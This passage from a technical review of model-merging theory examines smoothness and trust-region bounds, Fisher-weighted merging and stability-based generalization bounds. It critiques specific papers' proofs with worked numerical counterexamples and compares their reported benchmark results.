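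These measurements also describe one point, whereas β has to hold along the whole line. Let x run from 0 at model A to 1 at model B, and let the loss be 0.1 + 512·x⁴(1 − x)⁴. At both ends the loss is 0.1, and its slope and curvature are zero. The loss rises to 2.1 at the midpoint, but someone who measured only at the ends would predict no barrier.

A finite β may not exist. With ReLU, the gradient can jump when a unit switches on, so on a finite dataset the change in the gradient may exceed any fixed multiple of the distance between the weights. In smooth networks, the curvature can grow without limit as the weights grow. For example, if a model multiplies two weights a and b and has loss ½(ab − 1)², the curvature in a is b², which is 1 when b = 1 and 100 when b = 10. No single β covers all weights, so a proof has to fix a region of weights first.

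Measured sharpness is often high. Classical theory guarantees that each step of gradient descent lowers the loss if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how training tends to raise the sharpness until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate. The small networks in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) had a default learning rate of 0.01, which puts this limit at 200. With β = 200, the extra term at a distance of 0.5 is 6.25 instead of 0.125.

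Someone who has the relevant data can measure the merged model's loss on it. A bound would be most useful for data that nobody has collected, such as future harmful requests, but β would have to hold for the loss on those requests too.

### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

A trust region is a set of changes within which an approximation is reliable enough to act on. The best-known trust-region guarantees come from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

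Kakade and Langford introduced conservative policy iteration in 2002. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give a simplified version. The method mixes an old policy with a candidate:

π_new = (1 − α) · π_old + α · π_candidate

Write J for a policy's expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. J is hard to predict for a new policy, because changed actions lead to different states. A surrogate S ignores this and scores the new actions in the states that the old policy visits. The guarantee is

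J(π_new) ≥ S(π_new) − 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

where ε caps the candidate's expected gain or loss in any one state compared with the old policy. The penalty contains α² because the surrogate errs only when the mixture has already departed from the old policy and then departs again. Each of these has a probability roughly proportional to α.

Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. In their method, TRPO, the largest KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, taken over all states, replaces α²:

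J(π_new) ≥ S(π_new) − C · max KL(π_old‖π_new), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage that any single action has over the old policy's average. Choosing the policy that maximises the right-hand side cannot reduce performance. The old policy has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so its right-hand side equals J(π_old), and the maximum must be at least that high.

With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of only 0.001 subtracts 39.6 from the guaranteed reward. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. They instead use a fixed limit on KL divergence and replace the maximum over states with an average, which they call a heuristic. The practical algorithm therefore lacks the theorem's guarantee, although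 they report that it usually improves performance steadily.

The problem is worse for language models, because developers normally train them without discounting, and C grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that at γ = 1 a version of TRPO's trust region contains only the unchanged policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound that depends on the length of the answer instead of the discount. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of such a bound in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is at most 1 and the KL divergence at each token is at most δ, the surrogate's error for an answer of T tokens is at most T(T − 1)δ. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, that is 1,677. Their best improved bound lowers this to 4.1 under additional assumptions about the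 divergence. That is still larger than any possible change in expected reward, although they describe their guarantees as non-vacuous.

They also prove that a small average KL divergence does not guarantee a small maximum. For example, if a backdoor trigger is the one context in a million with a divergence of 1, and all the others have zero, the average is 0.000001 and the maximum is 1.

### Averaging weights is not like tossing a coin

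Conservative policy iteration mixes policies with a formula of the same form as the merging formula, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, but it averages action probabilities instead of weights. An agent can follow the mixed policy by tossing a biased coin before each action to choose between the two policies. Each action's probability therefore lies between the values the two policies give it, which averaging weights does not guarantee.

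For example, suppose a model refuses a request with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), where a and b are its two weights. Source A has weights (2, 2) and source B has (−2, −2), so ab = 4 in both and each refuses 98% of the time. Choosing between them by coin toss also gives a 98% refusal rate. Averaging their weights gives a merged model with weights (0, 0), which refuses 50% of the time. The KL divergence between the sources is zero, but from either source to the merged model it is about 0.60.

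TRPO's inequality holds for any two policies, so it still applies to the merged model. But using it requires knowing the largest KL divergence between the source and merged models over every possible state, which can't be determined from the distance between their weights alone. For small weight changes, Fisher information approximately relates the change in weights to the KL divergence.

A proved bound directly in terms of weights does exist for simpler policies. Papini and colleagues consider policies whose log-probabilities have first and second derivatives with known limits that hold for all weights. They show that standard Gaussian and softmax policies qualify. For any change Δθ, whether it comes from training or from a merge,

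J(θ + Δθ) − J(θ) ≥ ∇J(θ)·Δθ − (β/2)‖Δθ‖²

and they give a formula for β in terms of those limits, the largest reward and γ. If the limits and the largest reward all equal 1 and γ = 0.99, β comes to 2 million. The penalty then stays below 1 only if the weights move by less than 0.001. The two-weight model above doesn't even qualify, because its derivatives grow with its weights.

### Task arithmetic in a trust region

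*Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) brings the term "trust region" into model merging with a method called TATR. The paper first defines the knowledge conflict that source i causes for task j as task j's loss when the merge includes source i, minus its loss when the merge leaves source i out. A positive value means that adding source i hurt task j.

Measuring this directly would take a separate merge for every source, so they approximate it from the slope of the loss at the base model:

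conflict ≈ λ · ∇Lⱼ(θ₀) · τᵢ

The right-hand side is a sum over weights, and each weight contributes the slope for task j times the change that source i makes. TATR uses these products to decide which weights to leave alone:

1. For each task, compute the gradient at the base model on a few examples and average its absolute size, weight by weight.
2. For each weight, multiply each task's average by the absolute change in every other source's task vector, and add up the products.
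3. Rank the weights by this total and exclude those with the highest. Sun and colleagues find that excluding less than 1% is enough.
4. Apply task arithmetic to the rest. Excluded weights keep their base values.

The toy task vectors used earlier to compare merging methods were (0.8, −0.1, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.5, 0.6). Suppose the slopes have sizes (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) for the first task and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) for the second. The totals for the three weights are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.10. If TATR excludes one weight, it excludes the first, which has the largest total, and the merged change is (0, 0.4, 1.0) instead of (0.6, 0.4, 1.0). The first source loses its largest change because the second task is sensitive to that weight.

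On eight image tasks with a small CLIP model, TATR raised the average accuracy of task arithmetic from 69.1% to 72.8%. One example per task was enough to reach 72.3%, and sixteen gave 72.8%. A version without examples, which uses the size of each task vector in place of the gradient, reached 70.6%. On a larger CLIP model, the gain from TATR was smaller, from 84.5% to 85.3%. These results don't guarantee that the merged model will beat the base model on every task. On a dataset of car photographs, the small model merged with TATR scored 59.3%, slightly below the original base model's 59.7%.

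Sun and colleagues tested a merge that favoured the components of task vectors that point downhill for other tasks, which the straight-line approximation predicts will lower the loss. Average accuracy fell to 39.1%, below the base model's 48.0%. They attribute this to task vectors being too long for the approximation to hold, so the merge overshoots the minimum and the loss rises again. For example, if the loss is 2(x − 0.1)², its slope at x = 0 is −0.4, and the approximation predicts that a step of 0.8 will lower the loss by 0.32. That step actually raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.98, and only steps shorter than 0.2 lower it.

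This explanation also counts against TATR's own rule. A weight with a small slope passes the test, but a small slope doesn't mean the loss stays flat as the weight moves. With a loss of 2x², the slope at 0 is zero, so TATR would detect no conflict, yet a step of 0.8 raises the loss by 1.28. TATR's trust region is a list of weights, with no limit on how far they may move. This selection rule has good test results, but Sun and colleagues prove no bound on the conflict that remains.

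### Merging in many rounds

If long steps are the problem, developers can merge more often, though this requires control over the training. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* proposes many-shot merging, in which the source models start each round from the latest merged model, train separately on their own tasks and are then merged again. On Llama-3.2-3B, using five rounds instead of a single merge lowered the average loss from 2.97 to 2.00 for task arithmetic and from 1.81 to 1.66 for TIES.

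The paper's own method, METIS, adds loss-gap balancing. A task's loss gap is the loss of the last merged model on that task minus the loss after the new round of training, so it is large when merging has erased much of what the model learned. METIS weights each source in proportion to e^(gap/λ), where λ here controls how strongly the gaps affect the weights. With gaps of 1.0 and 0.2 and λ = 1, the two sources get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. METIS then drops changes that too few tasks support. On Llama-3.2-3B, it kept 87% of the specialist's score on its worst task, compared with 64% for the best single merge.

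The paper also offers a theorem that many-shot merging does at least as well as a single merge. It assumes a β-smooth loss, a learning rate of at most 1/β and one further condition. For the plain average of several models, the smoothness bound becomes

loss of the average ≤ average loss of the models + (β/2) · their mean squared distance from the average

where every loss is itself an average over all the tasks. The further condition is that the right-hand side is no larger for many-shot merging than for a single merge. The proof concludes that the left-hand side is no larger either, which does not follow. A lower ceiling does not imply a lower value.

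A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let the two tasks have losses ½(x − 1)² and 0.05(x − 100)², start both models at x = 0, and take two gradient steps with a learning rate of 1, which β = 1 permits.

| | First model | Second model | Average | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single merge after two steps | 1 | 19 | 10 | 222.75 |
| Merge after each step | 1 | 14.95 | 7.975 | 223.88 |

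The right-hand side is 23.9 lower for many-shot merging, so the condition holds by a wide margin, but its loss is higher. Merging after the first step moved the second model farther from a distant minimum that it still had to reach.

The paper reports that the condition held in experiments with four merging methods. But checking it requires both finished sets of models, and by then anyone can compare the two merged losses directly. The theorem also doesn't cover these experiments, because they used the adaptive optimiser AdamW for a full pass over the data in each round, while the theory assumes a single gradient step. In addition, methods such as TIES do not take the plain average that the proof requires.

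A second theorem states that loss-gap weights never raise the expected loss on the worst task compared with equal weights. Its proof also subtracts one upper bound from another, and it assumes that the reweighted update points at least as far downhill for that task as the equal-weight update and is at most as long. Even under these assumptions, the reweighted update can end at a higher loss if the loss curves more sharply along its direction.

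The measured improvements don't depend on these proofs, but they are improvements in average scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, merging in five rounds instead of one raised task arithmetic's benchmark average from 0.435 to 0.466 but lowered its XSTest safety score from 0.79 to 0.44.

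## What does Fisher information add?

Two merges can move the weights equally far but change the outputs by very different amounts, because the outputs are more sensitive to some weights than to others. Fisher information measures this sensitivity, and for small changes it converts a change in weights into a KL divergence. Since a small KL divergence limits how far two models' error rates can differ, a reliable conversion would be a big step towards a guarantee.

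Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to output y on input x, and let g be the gradient of ln p(y|x), which lists its slope with respect to each weight. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[ g gᵀ ]

where the average runs over inputs x from some dataset and outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions. The diagonal entries are the average squared slopes of single weights, and the other entries record how pairs of weights act together. The link to KL divergence takes four steps:

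1. Move the weights by δ. To second order, ln p(y|x) changes by g·δ + ½ δᵀKδ, where K is its matrix of second derivatives.
2. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is minus the average of this change, taken over the old model's predictions.
3. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their derivatives add up to 0. It follows that g averages to 0 and K averages to −F.
4. Therefore KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

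A model with a single weight w that refuses a request with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) has Fisher information p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p = 0.9. The KL divergence caused by a small change in w is approximately half the Fisher information times the square of the change. Lowering the refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.89 moves w by 0.106, and the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00051, close to the true value of 0.00052. Lowering the rate from 0.90 to 0.60 moves w by 1.79, and the formula gives 0.14, well below the true value of 0.23.

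### Fisher merging

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, use this matrix to decide how much say each source gets over each weight. They start from the Bayesian idea of a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights a model could have, given its training data. Training finds only one point, which they assume is a peak of the posterior. Near a peak, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θᵢ approximates the posterior, with the Fisher matrix Fᵢ as its precision (the inverse of its variance). Up to a constant, the log of this Gaussian is

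−½ (θ − θᵢ)ᵀ Fᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

The merged model is the point where the sum of these expressions over all sources is highest. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

θₘ = (F₁ + … + Fₙ)⁻¹ (F₁θ₁ + … + Fₙθₙ)

If all the Fisher matrices are equal, the merged weights are the plain average of the source weights. The number of entries in a full Fisher matrix is the square of the number of weights, so Matena and Raffel keep only the diagonal. Each merged weight is then an average of the corresponding source weights, weighted by their Fisher values.

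Suppose a weight is 1 in source A, with Fisher information 9, and 3 in source B, with Fisher information 1. Fisher merging gives (9 · 1 + 1 · 3)/10 = 1.2, and plain averaging gives 2. The predicted KL divergences are:

| | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher merging (1.2) | 0.18 | 1.62 | 1.8 |
| Plain average (2) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The total falls by almost two thirds, but source B does worse than under plain averaging. The method minimises a sum, so it can make one source worse to improve another.

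Estimating the diagonal of the Fisher matrix from N examples takes about as much computation as training on them. Matena and Raffel tested Fisher merging on three text classification tasks, combining five BERT models fine-tuned on the same task each time. It beat plain averaging on all three tasks and roughly matched an ensemble that ran all five models. They also merged an ImageNet classifier with versions fine-tuned on unusual images. With the setting that worked best on the unusual images, Fisher merging gave about 1% higher ImageNet accuracy than plain averaging.

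### Why the predicted divergence is not a bound

The expansion holds only as δ shrinks to zero, but merging can move weights far. This is a particular problem for near-certain behaviour. Suppose the single-weight model above refuses a request 99.9% of the time in source A (w = 6.9) and 50% of the time in source B (w = 0). Because p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to 1, A's Fisher information is only 0.001, against 0.25 for B. Fisher merging therefore produces a weight close to B's, and the merged model refuses 51% of the time, compared with 97% for the plain average. A small change in w would have left A's behaviour intact, but the merge moves it from 6.9 to nearly 0.

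Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix discards the interactions between weights. If the output depends on two weights only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal still predicts a divergence. If both rise by the same amount, the diagonal predicts only half the divergence that the full matrix does.

Many implementations also use the empirical Fisher, which takes y from the labels in the dataset instead of the model's predictions. For a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every example, the single-weight Fisher information is 0.09, but the empirical version is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (Tam, Bansal and Raffel, 2023) compared the two in merges of eight fully fine-tuned language models. With diagonal matrices estimated on validation data,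 the empirical Fisher gave 63.8% average accuracy and the true Fisher gave 62.8%. Estimating them on training data lowered these scores to 57.7% and 56.6%, so the choice of examples affected accuracy more than the choice of matrix.

Going from Fisher information to loss requires a well-trained source, though the KL formula does not. If the source is not at a minimum, the quadratic omits the gradient term g‖d‖ that appears in the earlier curvature bound.

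Fisher values also measure a weight's importance only on the data used to estimate them. If none of those examples calls for a refusal, weights that affect only refusals have a Fisher value of zero. When a weight's Fisher values are near zero in all the source models, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so Matena and Raffel copy the weight from one chosen model. They report that the choice of model hardly affected performance, but a test on the same tasks would not reveal the loss of a behaviour that those tasks never require.

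### An exact expression for merging error

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, compare a merge with the model that joint training on all the sources' data would have produced. They assume that fine-tuning minimises a task's loss Lₜ plus a penalty ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀH₀(θ − θ₀) for moving away from the base model θ₀, where H₀ sets the strength of the penalty for each direction. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so each source satisfies

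H₀(θₜ − θ₀) = −∇Lₜ(θₜ)

The jointly trained model θ* satisfies the same equation with the weighted sum of all the task gradients, evaluated at θ*. Subtracting the equations for the sources from the one for θ* gives the error of task arithmetic, where αₜ is the weight of task t:

θ* − θₘ = −Σ αₜ H₀⁻¹ [ ∇Lₜ(θ*) − ∇Lₜ(θₜ) ]

The bracket is the gradient mismatch, the difference between a task's gradient at the jointly trained model and at its own specialist. No approximation has entered so far, but the right-hand side contains θ*, which is exactly the model that merging is supposed to save people from training. Daheim and colleagues therefore approximate each gradient by a straight line, using the Hessian Hₜ of the task loss at the source. Solving for θ* then gives a new merging formula:

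θₘ = θ₀ + Σ αₜ (H₀ + Σ αₛHₛ)⁻¹ (H₀ + Hₜ)(θₜ − θ₀)

In practice, diagonal Fisher estimates replace the Hessians. In the earlier example, the weight is 1 in source A and 3 in source B. If the losses are quadratic with curvatures 9 and 1, the base weight is 0, H₀ = 1 and both tasks have α = 1, then joint training and the new formula both give 16/11, or about 1.45. Task arithmetic gives 4, plain averaging 2 and Fisher merging 1.2. Fisher merging's result is too low because the method ignores the pull towards the base model during fine-tuning.

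The formula is exact here only because the losses are quadratic. For real networks, Daheim and colleagues prove that it finds the peak of a Gaussian approximation to the joint posterior, but this proof does not limit how far the merged model is from θ*. In their experiments, gradient mismatch rose and fell with test error, which supports the analysis. The methods were hard to tell apart when they added four sentiment datasets to a RoBERTa text classifier, with average accuracies of 94.1% for plain averaging, 94.3% for Fisher merging, 94.5% for the new formula and 95.0% for joint training.

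A version of the formula can also remove behaviour. The small GPT-2 model produced toxic text for 15.4% of prompts. Subtracting a toxic task vector reduced this to 13.1%, while the new formula reduced it to 12.8% and damaged fluency less. In a dialogue model with 780 million parameters, an automatic judge found hallucinations in 31.5% of answers before editing, 11.8% after task arithmetic and 8.8% after the new formula.

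### Better and cheaper estimates of the matrix

Tam and colleagues try to recover the interactions between weights that the diagonal leaves out, using a method called MaTS. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the full Fisher matrix has about a trillion entries. The Kronecker-factored approximation replaces it with the Kronecker product of two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Adding these products across several models generally doesn't produce another Kronecker product, so no practical formula gives the merge directly. MaTS uses conjugate gradients, an algorithm that improves a solution step by step without inverting the large matrix.

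On eight language tasks, with validation data and the empirical Fisher, the Kronecker-factored version reached 76.1%, against 63.8% for the diagonal, so the interactions that the diagonal leaves out clearly matter. But the mathematics behind MaTS only covers solving the equation for the merged weights, and a more exact solution isn't necessarily a better model. When Tam and colleagues raised the limit on solver steps from 100 to 5,000, accuracy sometimes dropped significantly, and they suspect numerical instability. Their best-known result, 82.6% on eight image tasks, isn't evidence for better Fisher estimates either, because the standard MaTS recipe for fully fine-tuned models matches the layers' outputs and doesn't use Fisher information.

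In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) avoid computing the Fisher diagonal. As a stand-in, they reuse the running average of squared gradients that Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, already keeps. Adam averages the gradients in a batch and then squares the result, while the Fisher diagonal averages the squares. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the average square is 1 but the square of the average is 0. Adam's running average also includes gradients computed at earlier weights. Li and colleagues cite a proof that squaring the summed gradients gives the right matrix on average if the labels come from the model's own predictions. Training uses the dataset's labels, so the proof does not cover the reused values.

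Li and colleagues merged the last checkpoints of eight T5-Large language models. The average score was 48.5% for plain averaging, 53.6% for Fisher merging and 58.0% for Fisher merging with recycled values. Computing the Fisher values took about eight hours, while loading the recycled ones took under 0.1 seconds. When they merged each source's most accurate checkpoint instead, Fisher merging scored 59.0% and the recycled version 55.1%. The averages also obscured a severe failure on ROPES, a reading-comprehension task, where Fisher merging of the last checkpoints scored 12.6%, against 45.1% for plain averaging.

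### Averages on a curved space

The Fisher matrix changes across parameter space, so a formula that uses only its values at the sources becomes unreliable far from them. The Fisher–Rao distance accounts for this change. It is the length of the shortest path between two points, with each small step measured using the local Fisher matrix. A Karcher mean, also called a Fréchet mean, is a point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the sources. With ordinary straight-line distance, it is the plain average.

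Wang, Ye and Yin (2026), in *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher-Rao Manifold*, propose this mean as the target for merging language models. They can't compute Fisher–Rao distances for large models, so they use a sphere instead. For each block of weights, the method scales the source vectors to length 1, finds their Karcher mean on the sphere and restores a typical length. For example, the plain average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has length 0.71, while the mean on the sphere has length 1. This keeps the merged vector from shrinking, but the basic procedure uses no Fisher information, though Wang and colleagues say it can include Fisher estimates. They prove no bound on the difference between the sphere and the true geometry and give no global guarantee that the iteration converges.

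The method still performed well in tests. With two Qwen2.5-14B models, it averaged 0.597 over five benchmarks, against 0.577 for plain averaging. With five models, the scores were 0.610 and 0.542, and the method's performance stayed stable up to eleven models. It is less clear that the geometry explains these gains. According to Wang and colleagues, the method reduces to SLERP, an existing way to interpolate along a sphere, for two models. But SLERP scored 0.575 in the same test, so some of the advantage presumably comes from implementation details.

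da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, derive Fisher merging from the same kind of distance. They treat each source as a Gaussian over weights, with centre θᵢ and precision Fᵢ, and look for a Gaussian with centre θ and precision F that is close to all of them. The distance between two such Gaussians has no simple formula. Going through an intermediate Gaussian, with centre θ and precision Fᵢ, gives an upper bound:

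distance² ≤ 2(θ − θᵢ)ᵀFᵢ(θ − θᵢ) + 2 · (distance between Fᵢ and F)²

Dropping the last term of the bound and minimising the rest gives Fisher merging. The bound limits the distance between two approximate distributions over weights, but it doesn't limit the merged model's loss or the KL divergence between outputs.

da Silva and colleagues also point out that Fisher merging depends on which of several equivalent weight vectors represents a model. In the earlier attention example, query and key weights of (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are equivalent because both have a product of 1, but plain averaging gives a product of 1.56. Diagonal Fisher merging gives 0.59 for each weight and a product of 0.35. The full Fisher matrix gives 0.8 and 0.8, with a product of 0.64. In that last case the predicted KL divergence from both sources is exactly zero, although the function has changed.

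Their method, GeoMerge, aligns equivalent versions and then averages them. They developed it for low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices that many developers train instead of the full weights. On eight image tasks, it kept 77.1% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the best rival. By design, the choice between equivalent adapters doesn't affect the merge, but this doesn't guarantee that the merge will be accurate.

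### A bound in the subspace of task vectors

EpiMer, the method in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, comes closest to bounding the loss itself. It restricts the merge to a subspace built from the main directions of the task vectors. Even if the estimate of curvature in the full space is diagonal, its projection onto these directions contains interactions between them. EpiMer then applies the Fisher merging formula inside the subspace. The theorem states that

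average rise in loss ≤ ½ (√V + √R)² + remainder

V measures the conflict between tasks as the curvature-weighted squared distance, within the subspace, from the merged model to the sources. R is the corresponding penalty for the parts of the task vectors outside the subspace. With V = 0.04 and R = 0.01, the first part of the bound is 0.045. But the remainder is again a cubic term with no known constant. A cubic remainder also requires a condition on how fast the loss's second derivatives change, and the paper assumes only that they are continuous.

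Another theorem gives the exact advantage of accounting for curvature. In the example with weights 1 and 3, this is 3.2, the difference between the total losses of 5.0 and 1.8. This advantage applies to the quadratic approximation and may not carry over to accuracy. In the experiments, the largest of three CLIP image models had the highest predicted advantage but the smallest gain.

The tested procedure also differs from the one in the theorem. The mean shrank the task vectors too much, so the paper multiplies it by the number of tasks and a tuned factor. For eight tasks, the merge ends up eight times as far from the base model as the mean does. The inequality can still be used if V is recalculated, but V is then no longer at its minimum, and the unknown remainder may be much larger.

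On eight image tasks with the small CLIP model ViT-B/32, EpiMer reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a method that uses the same subspace without curvature and 65.3% for plain averaging. Most of the improvement over plain averaging therefore came from the choice of subspace. On the larger ViT-L/14, curvature added only 0.06 percentage points.

### How Fisher merging compares with plain averaging

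Several papers report scores for Fisher merging on the same eight image tasks, including *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) and *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026). Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Source | ViT-B/32, plain average | ViT-B/32, Fisher | ViT-L/14, plain average | ViT-L/14, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
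| Tam and colleagues | 65.8 | 66.3 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* | 65.9 | 68.3 | 79.5 | 82.2 |
| *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* | 65.3 | 53.9 | 79.1 | 72.0 |
| *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* | 66.3 | 69.1 | – | – |

The scores for plain averaging agree to within about a point, while those for Fisher merging differ by up to 15 points. The sources and tasks are nearly the same, so the larger spread probably comes from how the Fisher values were estimated. Daheim and colleagues found, for example, that adding about 10⁻¹⁰ to each Fisher value to avoid dividing by zero scored several points higher than raising all small values to 10⁻⁶.

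The lowest scores in the table may reflect an unusual estimate of Fisher information. The main text of the EpiMer paper describes averaging squared gradients, but the supplement, *Model Merging on Loss Landscapes*, describes squaring the average gradient for the Fisher merging baseline. The baseline's results for individual tasks are still informative. On ViT-B/32, Fisher merging beat plain averaging on the three tasks where the specialists were least accurate (cars, textures and scenes) and lost on the five where they exceeded 96%. On house numbers, for example, it scored 35.1%, against 64.7% for plain averaging. This pattern is expected if confident, accurate models have small gradients and therefore get little weight in the merge. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* reports a milder version of this pattern, with clear gains on the same three tasks and mixed results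 on the others.

Fisher merging's advantage over plain averaging does not consistently grow or shrink with more tasks. With 14 image tasks, *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* reports 66.3% for Fisher merging and 65.4% for plain averaging. With 13 tasks, *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (2026) reports 69.9% for Fisher merging and 65.2% for plain averaging. Fisher merging can also do worse than not merging. Tam and colleagues tried to improve a BERT model on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, by merging it with a model trained to recognise duplicate questions. The original model scored 75.5%, the plain average 78.3% and the Fisher merge 75.1%.

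Even when Fisher merging beats plain averaging, simpler methods may beat both. In *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged six T5-large language models. Accuracy was 62.5% for plain averaging, 69.9% for Fisher merging and 81.9% for task arithmetic with a tuned λ. Diagonal Fisher merging keeps every weight between the sources' values, so unlike task arithmetic it cannot strengthen a change that averaging has diluted. Lee and colleagues therefore combine Fisher weights with a separate scaling factor for each source. On the smaller T5-base, this raised accuracy from 72.6% for ordinary Fisher merging to 78.1%. However, choosing the factors took about 60 trial merges, each scored on labelled validation data.

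## Do statistical learning bounds cover merged models?

The bounds so far start from trained models and limit the effect of changing their weights. Statistical learning theory starts from the data and deals with how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. This difference is called the generalization gap, and a generalization bound is a proved upper limit on it.

The simplest bound concerns a model that someone fixed before seeing n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

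true error rate ≤ error rate on the examples + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Training breaks the condition, because it picks a model that does well on those particular examples. If training chooses among M possible models, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). With a million candidates, the term rises to 2.9 percentage points. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, which raises the term to about 23. The bound is then useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. A useful bound for neural networks must therefore depend on something other than the number of possible models.

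Merging adds two difficulties. Nobody trained the merged model on any data, so there is no reason to assume it does well even on the source models' training sets. The source models also learned from different kinds of data, and the bound has to cover every kind. It doesn't cover other kinds of input, such as a harmful request unlike anything in the training sets.

### A bound from stability

Li and colleagues build their bound for merged models on stability, the amount by which the trained weights shift when one training example changes. The link to generalization takes three steps:

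1. Replace one training example with a fresh one and train again. The new model has seen the fresh example, and the original model has not.
2. Compare the two models' losses on the fresh example. Averaged over all such replacements, the difference equals the generalization gap.
3. If the two weight vectors are close together and the loss is smooth, the two losses must also be close.

Their main theorem limits the excess error, which is the merged model's true loss minus the lowest training loss that any single model could reach on all the tasks together. With N sources and merging weights λᵢ,

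expected excess error ≤ 8(β + 1)η² · Σ λᵢKᵢ(σᵢ² + 3bᵢζᵢ²)/nᵢ + (2C + 1) · [ χ² · Σ λᵢζᵢ² + (χ² + 1) · ε ]

The first part measures instability, which grows with longer training and larger steps and falls with more data. The second measures how far the merged model is from the best compromise between the tasks. ε is another bound on the merged model's squared gradient, built from the same constants.

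| Symbol | Meaning | Can someone who downloads the sources find it out? |
|---|---|---|
| η, Kᵢ, bᵢ, nᵢ | Learning rate, training steps, batch size and number of training examples | Only if the supplier published them |
| σᵢ² | Random variation in the gradient from one example to another | Not without the training data |
| ζᵢ² | Largest squared difference between task i's gradient and the average over all tasks | Not without every task's data |
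| β | Smoothness of the loss | No practical method for large networks |
| C | Largest ratio of remaining training loss to squared gradient | No, because the lowest possible training loss is unknown |
| χ² | A measure of how unequal the merging weights are, zero for a plain average | Yes |

Li and colleagues note that the training settings of public models are often unavailable. The bound also applies to the average error over random datasets and training runs, so the error of a particular merge can exceed it.

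The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The loss is β-smooth between any two weight vectors.
2. The gradient from a random batch is correct on average, with a variance of at most σᵢ²/bᵢ.
3. The limit ζᵢ² holds at every weight vector. Two quadratic losses with different curvatures already violate this, because their gradients drift apart without limit as the weights grow.
4. The merging weights are non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes subtracting a task vector, as well as the larger scaling factors with which task arithmetic often beats plain averaging.
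5. The merged model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most C times its squared gradient. This is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

The last assumption takes for granted much of what a user wants to know. In the earlier example of a model that refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), averaging the two sources gives weights of (0, 0) and a refusal rate of 50%. If refusing is correct, this average has a loss of 0.69 but a gradient of zero, so no value of C satisfies the condition. Li and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that sources fine-tuned from one good base lie in a region where such conditions hold approximately. But this defense assumes that the merged model stays in that region, which a guarantee is supposed to establish.

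### The step size in the theorem and in the experiments

The two halves of the proof place conflicting requirements on the learning rate η. The bound on the gradient sets η = √(N/K), where K is the average number of steps, while the stability bound needs η ≤ 1/(8Kβ). Both can hold only if β ≤ 1/(8√(NK)). For N = 8 sources and K = 1,000 steps, that means β ≤ 0.0014, an almost perfectly flat loss. By comparison, the small networks discussed earlier can reach a sharpness of around 200.

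The experiments do not use the theorem's learning rate either. That rate, √(N/K), would be between 0.04 and 0.11 for the 6 to 12 sources and 1,000 to 4,000 steps tested. Li and colleagues trained their ResNets at 0.001 to 0.01 and their vision transformers at 0.000005 to 0.00002, so the transformer rates were thousands of times lower than the theorem prescribes. They also trained the transformers with Adam, while the theorem assumes plain SGD. They argue that Adam changes the bound's coefficients but not its form.

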